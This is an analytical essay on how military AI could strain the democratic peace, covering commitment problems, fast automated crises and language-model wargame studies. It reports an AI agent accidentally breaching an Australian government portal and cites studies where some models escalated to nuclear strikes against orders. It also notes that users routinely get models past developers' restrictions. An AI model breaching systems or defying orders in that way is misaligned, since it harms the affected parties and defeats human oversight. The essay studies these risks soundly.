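Voluntary disclosure has since improved. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models during training and had warned the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. But even the company struggles to establish what its agents have done. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told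 the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the search.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the American government ordered or knew of the breach, so it is not evidence that the United States would attack Australia. It is also weak evidence about how well AI could penetrate a military network. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a statistics portal is a much easier target than a defence ministry.

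The incident is better evidence about detection. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. The parliamentary questions, the released documents and the proposed law all followed from that report. If a state had ordered the operation, which is the case that worries other governments most, there would probably have been no report, because the state would have had no reason to make one and secrecy laws could have stopped the company from doing so.

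The incident also suggests that a victim could find it hard to tell an accident from an attack. Kwon said that others might intentionally do what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. A government caught using an AI agent against another democracy could therefore blame a badly behaved model. The best evidence against that excuse would be the agent's instructions and the record of what it did, which the attacker or its supplier would hold.

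## Sudden shifts in power and promises not to exploit them

Even if Estmark could see everything Norvia had built, it might still have a reason to attack. Inspectors can find out what Norvia can do now, but not what it will choose to do once it is far stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will hold later. Commitment problems are a standard explanation of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to keep it from becoming stronger.

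### Why a rising state's promise may fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they hide or exaggerate their strength, and partly because nobody can enforce a bargain between states after the balance of power has changed.

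*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how a shift in power can lead to war. To avoid a war, a weak but rising state has to promise its stronger neighbour at least as much as the neighbour could secure by fighting. Once the rising state is strong, it gains by breaking that promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the neighbour expects this and fights while it is still stronger.

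Suppose two countries, Norvia and Estmark, equally share a gas field that yields 1 a year. Both value a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today, so the whole field is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Norvia is about to field a powerful military AI system. If they fight over the gas field this year, Estmark has a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, but from next year its chance falls to 0.2. A war costs Estmark 1 whenever it happens.

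To keep the peace, Norvia offers Estmark all of this year's gas and promises to return to equal shares afterwards. It cannot offer more this year because the field yields only 1 a year. If Norvia keeps its promise, Estmark gets 1 now and half of each year's gas from then on, a share worth 5 next year and 4.5 today. If Norvia instead exploits its new strength, which it does with probability *q*, it will offer Estmark only as much as Estmark could get by fighting from its weaker position.

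| Outcome for Estmark | War costs 1 | War costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 |
| War next year | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 | 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so it gives way and gets 0 |
| Peace, promise kept | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Peace, promise broken | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Expected value of peace | 5.5 − 3.6*q* | 5.5 − 4.5*q* |
| War pays if *q* exceeds | 1.5/3.6, about 0.42 | 3.5/4.5, about 0.78 |

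In the second column, Estmark would lose more by fighting next year than by giving up the field, so its later payoff can't fall below zero. A costlier war makes Estmark willing to tolerate a much higher risk of betrayal. If machines fought for Estmark and war cost it nothing, the risk it would tolerate would fall to about 0.19. The weapons that make voters less cautious therefore also make preventive war more tempting.

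Norvia doesn't want this war either. A guaranteed third of the gas every year after the first would leave Estmark as well off as fighting, and Norvia would keep the other two thirds. But once Norvia is stronger, it could cut Estmark's share to a tenth, and Estmark would have to accept.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If Estmark's chance of winning fell by 0.06 a year, it would take five years to drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Norvia could then compensate Estmark for each year's loss out of that year's gas, and Estmark would have no reason to fight even if it knew that Norvia would exploit every advantage. Slow progress in AI would give states time to adjust in this way.

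### Whether a democracy would exploit its power

Regime type matters in the example because it can affect *q*. Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) gives one reason why a democracy's *q* might be low. Conquering a neighbour rarely lowers a citizen's taxes or improves public services, whereas a king who takes territory gets more people to tax. If a larger state would be more efficient, the citizens of two democracies would do better to unite peacefully than to fight.

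That is a good argument against annexation, but a stronger state has easier ways to exploit a weaker one. Norvia could demand military bases, mining rights or favorable terms for its companies, which might benefit a few firms or a leader's reputation. The American demands over Greenland were partly of this kind.

Elections create a further difficulty, because the government that makes a promise may not be the one that must keep it. Suppose Norvia's present government has a *q* of 0.1 and the opposition a *q* of 0.9. If the chance that the opposition takes over is *s*, the overall risk is 0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9*s*, or 0.1 + 0.8*s*. That exceeds 0.42 once *s* is above about 0.40, and a 40 per cent chance of losing office is quite normal for a democratic government. Estmark might therefore have a reason to attack even if it trusts Norvia's present government.

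The result depends on the opposition being very likely to exploit its power. If the opposition's *q* were 0.5, its chance of taking over would have to be about 79 per cent before war became the better choice. Most changes of government in established democracies alter foreign policy much less than even a *q* of 0.5 implies. Denmark had seen decades of such changes in the United States before 2025, which is probably why so few Danes had planned for an American president who would not rule out force.

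Autocracies have this problem too. A dictator may stay for thirty years, but he can change his mind, and his successor is often harder to predict than the winner of an election. Voters can also remove a government that abuses its power. Their ability to do so is reassuring when the advantage is an ordinary one that a later government can give up, but less so when it lets one government do permanent damage in a single term.

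### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a United States that obtains powerful AI well before its adversaries. They worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. They argue that fear of such a lead might drive a government to take extreme risks to prevent it, though they don't claim that AI will provide one.

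They distinguish two reasons promises might fail. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that today's incentives may be too weak to bind a much stronger state. A fine or a lost trade deal that would hurt now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. How a state behaves while others can resist it is also a poor guide to how it will behave when they can't.

The second is the type shift problem. A state can shift between restraint and aggression as its officials or their aims change, but models of signalling usually assume that it won't. Adversaries may also expect overwhelming power to corrupt whoever gets it. In Patell and Guest's model, a threatened state attacks if the chance that a restrained rival turns aggressive is greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the loss from a preventive conflict and *V* the loss from being dominated. If domination would be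 ten times as bad as the conflict, a risk above 10 per cent is enough. The gas field gives the same kind of ratio, since Estmark loses 1.5 from war and 3.6 from betrayal, compared with an honest peace.

Audience costs, the political penalties leaders face at home for breaking public promises, are the obvious way for a democracy to make its promises believable, but Patell and Guest doubt that they would work against a decisive advantage. The penalty would have to exceed everything an aggressive leader hoped to gain, which could be enormous. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that no longer needed them could ignore that.

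A promise not to exploit a sudden shift in power may be somewhat stronger when made to a fellow democracy than to an adversary such as China. In Tomz and Weeks's experiments, people thought it less moral to attack a democracy than a non-democracy, so they might also object more to betraying one. These objections would make breaking the promise more politically damaging, but the damage wouldn't increase with the size of the prize. They would therefore help more when the prize is a gas field than when it is control of the world.

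### Ways of showing restraint

A government in this position cannot prove its good intentions by spending money or accepting some other loss. Such signals work in many other settings because only a sincere state thinks the loss worthwhile. Here, an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it expects to dominate its rivals afterwards, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept. Patell and Guest show that this holds whether the state takes the loss all at once or in instalments.

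Talks are an easier way for a government to reassure others, but they are weaker evidence that it will keep its promises. Regular meetings at least let other governments notice when its aims begin to change. Appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty may also help, but only while those officials remain in office.

Democracies can give a legislature real power to refuse, a remedy that autocracies can't easily copy. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require consultation before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. It could also demand earlier notice of covert action and end the rule that lets the Pentagon tell only a handful of legislators about its most secret programmes. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces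 and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might not meet either condition. Publicising new limits on AI weapons could also alarm other states by suggesting that such weapons were close. And since one Congress can repeal what another has passed, laws slow a type shift more than they prevent it.

Other proposals aim to make exploitation technically difficult. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave, or use special chips to block dangerous capabilities. If this worked perfectly, a change of government wouldn't matter, because the AI would refuse to help attack another country. But users regularly get models to do things developers tried to prevent, and the chips could take several years to develop. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help invent a weapon or build a successor that would not refuse.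 Other states would also need to confirm that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere, which is the hardest kind of verification.

Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only after an enemy had attacked. A shield would have to detect correctly whether an attack was under way, even though its owner and its enemies would both have reasons to fool it. A weapon that switches off outside a fixed area is simpler, because it only has to track its own location. Neither would reassure a neighbour much if the owner also kept a large arsenal of ordinary weapons.

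Perhaps the most promising of their speculative ideas is for a country to back its promise with a hostage. The United States, for example, could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, so the penalty would not depend on voters punishing their leaders. But the loss would have to be large enough to matter to a state with powerful AI, and that state might be able to take the chips back by force. Another version would automatically disable some of the country's own data centres or weapons if sensors detected that it had struck first, but a false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

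Allies could probably pledge an asset as security for a promise more easily than enemies could. American companies already run large data centres in Ireland and the Netherlands, although nobody put them there as a pledge and few governments would want to call them one.

A rising state can also limit how strong it becomes. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that states have created demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. If Norvia limited its new system so that Estmark's chance of winning fell only to 0.44, Estmark would have no reason to fight even if it expected the worst. Estmark would not need to trust Norvia's intentions, but Norvia would have to give up most of its lead and Estmark would have to be able to see that it had done so.

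Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough if adversaries are sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Real governments would be much less sure. Suppose Estmark sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that Norvia will get it if so, and a 90 per cent chance that Norvia would then exploit it. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.23, well under the threshold of 0.42. Modest reassurance may therefore be enough, so it matters whether a decisive advantage is plausible at all.

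### Whether AI could give a decisive advantage

Those who think AI could suddenly shift the balance of power usually start from the idea that AI will speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out their reasoning and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons. The leading state might use cyberattacks to disable its rivals' means of retaliation, or flood a battlefield with false information.

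Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state could cancel nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent system could not give its owner a reliable estimate of the odds. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, which is poor and small but very dangerous to invade.

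The results of formal models depend largely on their premises. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence dominates the others completely, and so finds no safety in waiting. It also shows why nuclear deterrence works differently. If retaliation for a failed first strike would do the attacker 100 units of harm and the strike itself would do none, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 11 units. At a 50 per cent chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 100. Fearon in effect argues that AI would not raise the chance of success enough to make a strike worthwhile, or make anyone confident that it had.

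Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. They are right that nobody can rule out such a threat, but Fearon's obstacles are physical and organisational as well as intellectual. Somebody would have to build the sensors and missiles, and the other side would probably notice.

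Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for most democracies, because it applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Of the 87 countries that V-Dem counts as democracies, four have them: the United States, Britain, France and, though it has never confirmed this, Israel. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. The United States could have what amounts to a decisive advantage over Denmark without having one over China.

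This also makes preventive war between democracies less likely, though for an unwelcome reason. The nuclear democracies have less reason to fear a shift in power, and the other 83 have no hope of successfully attacking one of them. If the United States exploited a lead in AI, a weaker democracy would probably give way, as Germany largely had to in the Ruhr. The gas field example applies best to two democracies of similar strength without nuclear weapons or a common protector, and few such pairs have a serious dispute.

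### Whether states would strike first

Estimates of the risk of preventive war over AI vary widely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. Rendall and colleagues say that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another for training software. They still think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

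Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act sooner, but by sabotage. Under their proposal, as described in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), rivals would sabotage the projects of any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and the threat of this would deter such bids. Michael Mazarr has since argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* for mutual restraint and assurance instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would focus on making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances, which has the advantage of not relying on anyone's promises.

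Sabotage is a more realistic worry than war among democracies, which have acted covertly against other elected governments before. A government would lose far less through sabotage than through war, so sabotage can look worthwhile even when the risk of betrayal is much lower.

In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants played American officials responding to news of artificial general intelligence. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Belief in a decisive advantage could thus weaken the procedures that make a democracy's promises credible. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430* that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI might become could make preventive attacks more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant seems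 worse, since they would then learn about it during a crisis.

### Whether democracies fight preventive wars

In 1992 Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, though declining autocracies often had. In his account, declining democracies accommodated rising democracies, and armed themselves or formed defensive alliances against rising autocracies. Britain's acceptance of American power around 1900 is the classic case of accommodation.

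Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, offer a reason for such restraint. In their model, the leader of a full democracy loses the typical voter's support by attacking a country that isn't hostile. A preventive war is an attack on a country for what it might do later, so it should be hard to justify to voters. This reasoning may not apply to partial democracies, whose leaders may lose power for looking weak but not for attacking. In data from 1816 to 2000, these states were the more aggressive ones.

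Schweller's absolute claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars has held up poorly. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Jack Levy argued that they do. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt had bought a large quantity of Soviet-bloc arms and would soon be able to use them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons it feared Iraq would acquire, and in 2025 American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. All the targets were autocracies, so the record supports a narrower claim, that democracies have not fought preventive wars against each other. But democracies have rarely had strong reasons to fear each other's rise.

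The experiments on public opinion are a further reason not to rely on voters alone, because many of Tomz and Weeks's American respondents supported a preventive strike, even against a democracy.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The nearest historical parallel to a decisive lead in AI is the United States' nuclear monopoly, which lasted from its first bomb test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The United States had a reason to exploit its monopoly and, since the monopoly could not last, a reason to fight before losing it. Burdette and Demelash consider the second reason more dangerous.

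When only the United States had atomic bombs, some officers and public figures called for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union or an attack on it, but American leaders did neither. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed such control at the United Nations, but it would give up its own bombs only after inspections were in place, and the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air. A major review of American strategy in 1950 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

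The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is some evidence that a democracy can hold a great advantage without using it fully, even against an autocracy. But the advantage was smaller than it looks. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe in a war. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so leaders felt less pressure to act before the monopoly ended. The Berlin blockade suggests that Soviet leaders did not regard the monopoly as decisive. With thousands of bombs and no Soviet army in Germany, Truman might have chosen differently.

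The wartime nuclear agreements between the United States and Britain are a better test of promises between democracies. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945. In August 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of these agreements, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain.

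The United States kept the promise not to attack but broke the promise to share. A new president and a legislature that didn't know about the agreement, worried about Soviet spies, were enough to break it, even though nobody in Washington had become hostile to Britain. Patell and Guest's type shift can therefore happen without an aggressive leader. Secret promises are especially vulnerable to it, because legislators and voters can't defend a promise they don't know about.

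Britain responded by building its own bomb rather than making threats. A small group of ministers secretly made the decision in January 1947, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. But they also didn't want to depend on Washington, and the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had complained about the way his American counterpart talked to him. A year later Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952, and Congress allowed close nuclear cooperation again only in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could manage without American help.

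## Crises that move faster than legislatures

A shift in power usually takes months or years, and governments can negotiate while it happens. A clash between automated forces could be over in a minute. That speed matters because one explanation of the democratic peace is that democracies are slow to fight.

### Russett's argument from delay

Bruce Russett argued in *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993) that a democratic leader who wants a large war has to win over a cabinet, a legislature and much of the public, which takes time. Foreign leaders know this, so when two democracies quarrel, each expects to have time for talks and mediation, and neither fears a surprise attack. An autocrat can attack with less warning, so a democracy facing one has more reason to strike first.

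The argument depends on what each side expects of the other. If Estmark believes Norvia's machines could attack before Norvia's parliament met, the parliament no longer reassures Estmark, even if Norvia has no such plan.

Delay did leave time for a settlement in 2013, though the opponent was an autocracy. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus on 21 August, Britain and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. The House of Commons voted against taking part on 29 August. Two days later President Obama said he would ask Congress to approve the strikes. Before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, though Syria secretly kept some. Waiting was fairly safe because Syria could not use the time to attack either country.

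### How three democracies authorise force

The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress last used it in 1942. Presidents order limited strikes on their own authority and report to Congress within 48 hours.

British law does not require a parliamentary vote before military action. Since the Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, governments have often sought its approval first, and David Cameron dropped plans to strike Syria after losing a vote in 2013. But Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in 2024.

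Germany is stricter, because its Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that parliament, the Bundestag, must approve armed deployments in advance. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, the Bundestag took until 4 December to approve German support for the campaign against Islamic State. In an emergency, however, the government may act first and seek approval afterwards. In 2011 German soldiers flew into Libya to evacuate civilians, and the government never sought approval. The court ruled in 2015 that it did not have to, because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could have voted on it, and the same reasoning would exempt a clash lasting one minute.

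None of the three countries requires a vote before its forces defend themselves. Faster crises would therefore remove little legislative delay from self-defence and short strikes, except in planned German operations. Legislatures have more influence over long wars, which need money and public support.

Automation mainly removes the time that officers, ministers and diplomats have to think. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers kept Cold War proxy conflicts from growing into a direct war partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. This is a judgement drawn from history. Even with those hours, a few officials made the decisions rather than legislatures.

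### Authority given in advance

Armed forces already let machines make some decisions that must be made in seconds. Since about 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. Ministers and commanders decide beforehand when crews may switch such a system on and what it may shoot at.

Governments also delegate cyber operations. A 2018 American law lets the president order the military to disrupt continuing cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran without a new vote each time. All four are autocracies, which is weak evidence that legislators are more willing to give up their power to delay action when the opponent is not a democracy.

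Automated weapons belonging to one democracy have already hit another's aircraft. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane towing its target. Both crew members survived. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as a missile, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet.

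A short delay might therefore have saved two lives. But neither accident caused a crisis between the governments, because nobody thought the shooting was deliberate.

### A clash between Norvia and Estmark

Suppose Norvia and Estmark both claim a small island. Norvia patrols the waters around it with armed drones, and Estmark uses crewed boats with automated guns. The table shows how a fault in one drone could lead to a crisis, and where somebody could stop it.

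| Time | What happens | Possible check | The check fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Ministers approve rules for automated fire | Legislators demand narrower rules | The rules are secret, or legislators think the systems are purely defensive |
| 0 seconds | A Norvian drone loses its navigation signal and flies towards an Estmark boat, whose system classifies it as a missile | An operator refuses to fire | The operator has too little time or trusts the system too much |
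| 5 seconds | The boat destroys the drone, and other Norvian drones fire on the boat, killing three sailors | Norvia's rules make drones withdraw unless they are under attack themselves | The rules let one drone defend another |
| 40 seconds | Norvia's cyber defences blame an Estmark military server for the lost signal and disable it, cutting Estmark's link to its fleet | A commander must approve any action in a foreign network | Ministers gave that approval in advance |
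| 20 minutes | Both defence ministers see records suggesting that the other side attacked first | They call each other and pull their forces back | They cannot reach each other or their forces, or neither believes the other |
| 2 days | Both parliaments meet | They refuse to support retaliation | The deaths have made backing down too costly politically |

The automated part lasts less than a minute. Unless the machines have permission to keep widening their attacks, a war requires people to decide to continue fighting. The last two checks therefore matter most, and they still work at human speed. Automation weakens them indirectly, because sailors are dead, records conflict and communications are broken before ministers have made any decision.

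The six checks offer less protection than six independent ones would, because three of them (the operator's time, the drones' rules and the approval for cyber action) depend on how much authority ministers delegated. Suppose, as an invented example, that each check fails three times in ten. If the failures were independent, all six checks would fail in about one such accident in 1,400. If those three always failed together, all six would fail in about one in 120.

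### Pairs with forces facing each other

A good objection to this scenario is that such an accident requires armed forces already deployed against each other, and most democracies have none deployed against another democracy. If a French military drone went astray over Germany, the two governments would probably settle the matter by phone. The Patriot shooting supports this objection, since Britain and the United States treated it as a terrible mistake by an ally.

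The objection applies less well to Greece and Turkey, which dispute islets and airspace in the Aegean although both belong to NATO. In January 1996 they came close to fighting over two uninhabited islets, until American diplomats persuaded them to withdraw. In May 2006 a Greek and a Turkish fighter jet collided while one was shadowing the other, and the Greek pilot died. The two foreign ministers spoke by phone within hours and contained the dispute. Polity scored both countries as democracies in both years.

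Nord and colleagues classify Turkey as an electoral autocracy for 2025, so a clash now would not count as one between democracies. But the two countries' ships and aircraft have kept confronting each other as Turkey's classification has changed. If Turkey became a democracy again, they would have the same disputes and possibly much faster weapons.

Japan and South Korea are a harder case for the objection, because V-Dem classified both as democracies in 2018. That December, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of pointing its fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target, at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea denied it. The plane's crew could question the ship by radio and fly away, but an automated system might treat a radar signal like this as the start of an attack. Both countries are allied with the United States, though not with each other, and they did not agree on steps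 to prevent a repeat until June 2024.

The objection therefore holds for the great majority of pairs of democracies, but this is because of where their forces are and what they dispute, and has little to do with institutional delay.

### Whether war suits automation

Armed forces may also struggle to automate as much as the scenario assumes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI succeeds in business because companies can supply plenty of good data and agree on what they want. Armies at war tend to lack both, because enemies hide and change their methods, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about the war's aims.

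Lindsay examines eight conditions, drawn from work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, that make a task suitable for machine learning. They include clear goals and feedback, large sets of past examples, and a problem that does not change rapidly. He finds that war complicates all eight. Tolerance of error looks like the easiest condition to meet, except in nuclear operations.

He also repeats a warning by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence system. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers normally make military software reliable by fixing it while it is in use, sometimes flying out to ships to do so, but a missile war might last only 30 to 90 minutes.

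Lindsay concludes that automation will work best in routine, bureaucratic work such as logistics and administration. If he is right, fully automated war is distant. But armed forces automate tasks much narrower than running a campaign, such as shooting down an approaching missile, because people are too slow. Parnas's warning applies here too. Democracies have hardly ever fought each other, so an automated system would have few real examples of hostile encounters between them, and its first serious test might come during a crisis.

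Lindsay's claim that judgement remains a human task looks weaker than it did in 2023. Language models now compare military options and explain their choices, although that doesn't mean they choose well.

### Language models as crisis advisers

In the hours after a clash, both defence ministries would want a list of options, and language models might help write it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes an early test in which models ran eight imaginary countries without human oversight. The models chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and all five were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later study of 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not reduce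 the risk and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

Descriptions of leaders can change how language models act in a simulated crisis. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), models played the leaders of two invented countries that both wanted the same province. Changing the leaders' personas, for example by telling one to avoid war at all costs, changed how often fighting broke out. A researcher could change the adversary's regime type just as easily. Tomz and Weeks did this with people, changing nothing else, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with models.

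In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked a small OpenAI model to rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100, varying seven factors across five scenarios. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23, while heavy losses and other drawbacks each had a much smaller effect. An AI adviser that responded this way would do little to restrain a government whose voters had stopped worrying about war.

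Chupilkin's seven factors did not include the adversary's regime type. The only scenario that described the target as having an elected government had the lowest average score, 30. But that target was also an island the attacker claimed as its own province, and two other scenarios scored only about two points higher, so this is very weak evidence of restraint towards democracies.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) studied a dispute between democracies. Eight recent models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in the Greenland crisis. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, and much less when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. The study had no matching dispute with an autocracy for comparison. About a third of the archived games contained mock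 data instead of real model responses, though most of the English-language games, on which the main results depend, were real.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on time pressure, from 21 simulated nuclear crises played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 meant full nuclear war. The deadlines fixed when a game would end but did not shorten the time for thought, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. The result therefore suggests what a model may do when it is about to lose, not how it behaves when it has only seconds to decide.

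Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and twice they turned a severe but limited choice by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. The games rewarded gaining territory, which may partly explain this. But having time to reach a settlement helps little if an adviser never suggests giving anything up. One side was always led by an elected president and the other by a party leader, so the results cannot show whether two democracies would have done better.

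In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 nuclear scenarios, repeating each question five times. They varied the country the model was advising, but not the regime type of its opponent. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The countries did not divide into Western and non-Western groups, since France scored about the same as Russia. Some of the differences may reflect real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

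Asking each question five times was the most useful addition to the earlier research. Models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already examined inconsistency in older models, using crises that included one between Greece and Turkey over waters around Cyprus. A minister who had a few minutes to decide and asked a model only once would not know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice.

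## Whether democracies race each other, and whether rivals can hold back

The clash over the island could not have happened if Norvia had had no armed drones and Estmark no automated guns. Both governments chose to build these weapons in peacetime, long before the clash. The record of past wars is a poor guide to such choices.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two governments, Norvia and Estmark, can each either race to build a powerful military AI system or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If Norvia thinks Estmark will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to Norvia and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Norvia should hold back if *p* is above one half. If racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3, *p* must be above two thirds. If it is worth 5, racing is better whatever Estmark does.

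Game theorists call the first two cases trust dilemmas, because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. The last is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off if neither did.

Regime type can matter here only by changing trust or payoffs. Norvia might think a democracy more likely to keep an agreement, which raises *p*. It might also mind less if a democracy got ahead. If that raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, and racing alone is worth 3, Norvia needs only a one in three chance that Estmark will hold back to do so itself. But if racing alone is worth 5, the extra half point doesn't change Norvia's choice. Friendship can make a country less afraid of falling behind without necessarily making it less interested in getting ahead.

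Scholars disagree about which payoffs fit advanced AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a state that slows down for safety becomes less secure. The coefficient changes how much a rival's progress hurts a state but not how much the state gains from its own, so two friendly states would race as readily as two enemies. The formula gives this result because it leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, which the paper justifies by calling domination an immediate danger and losing control of AI a future one.

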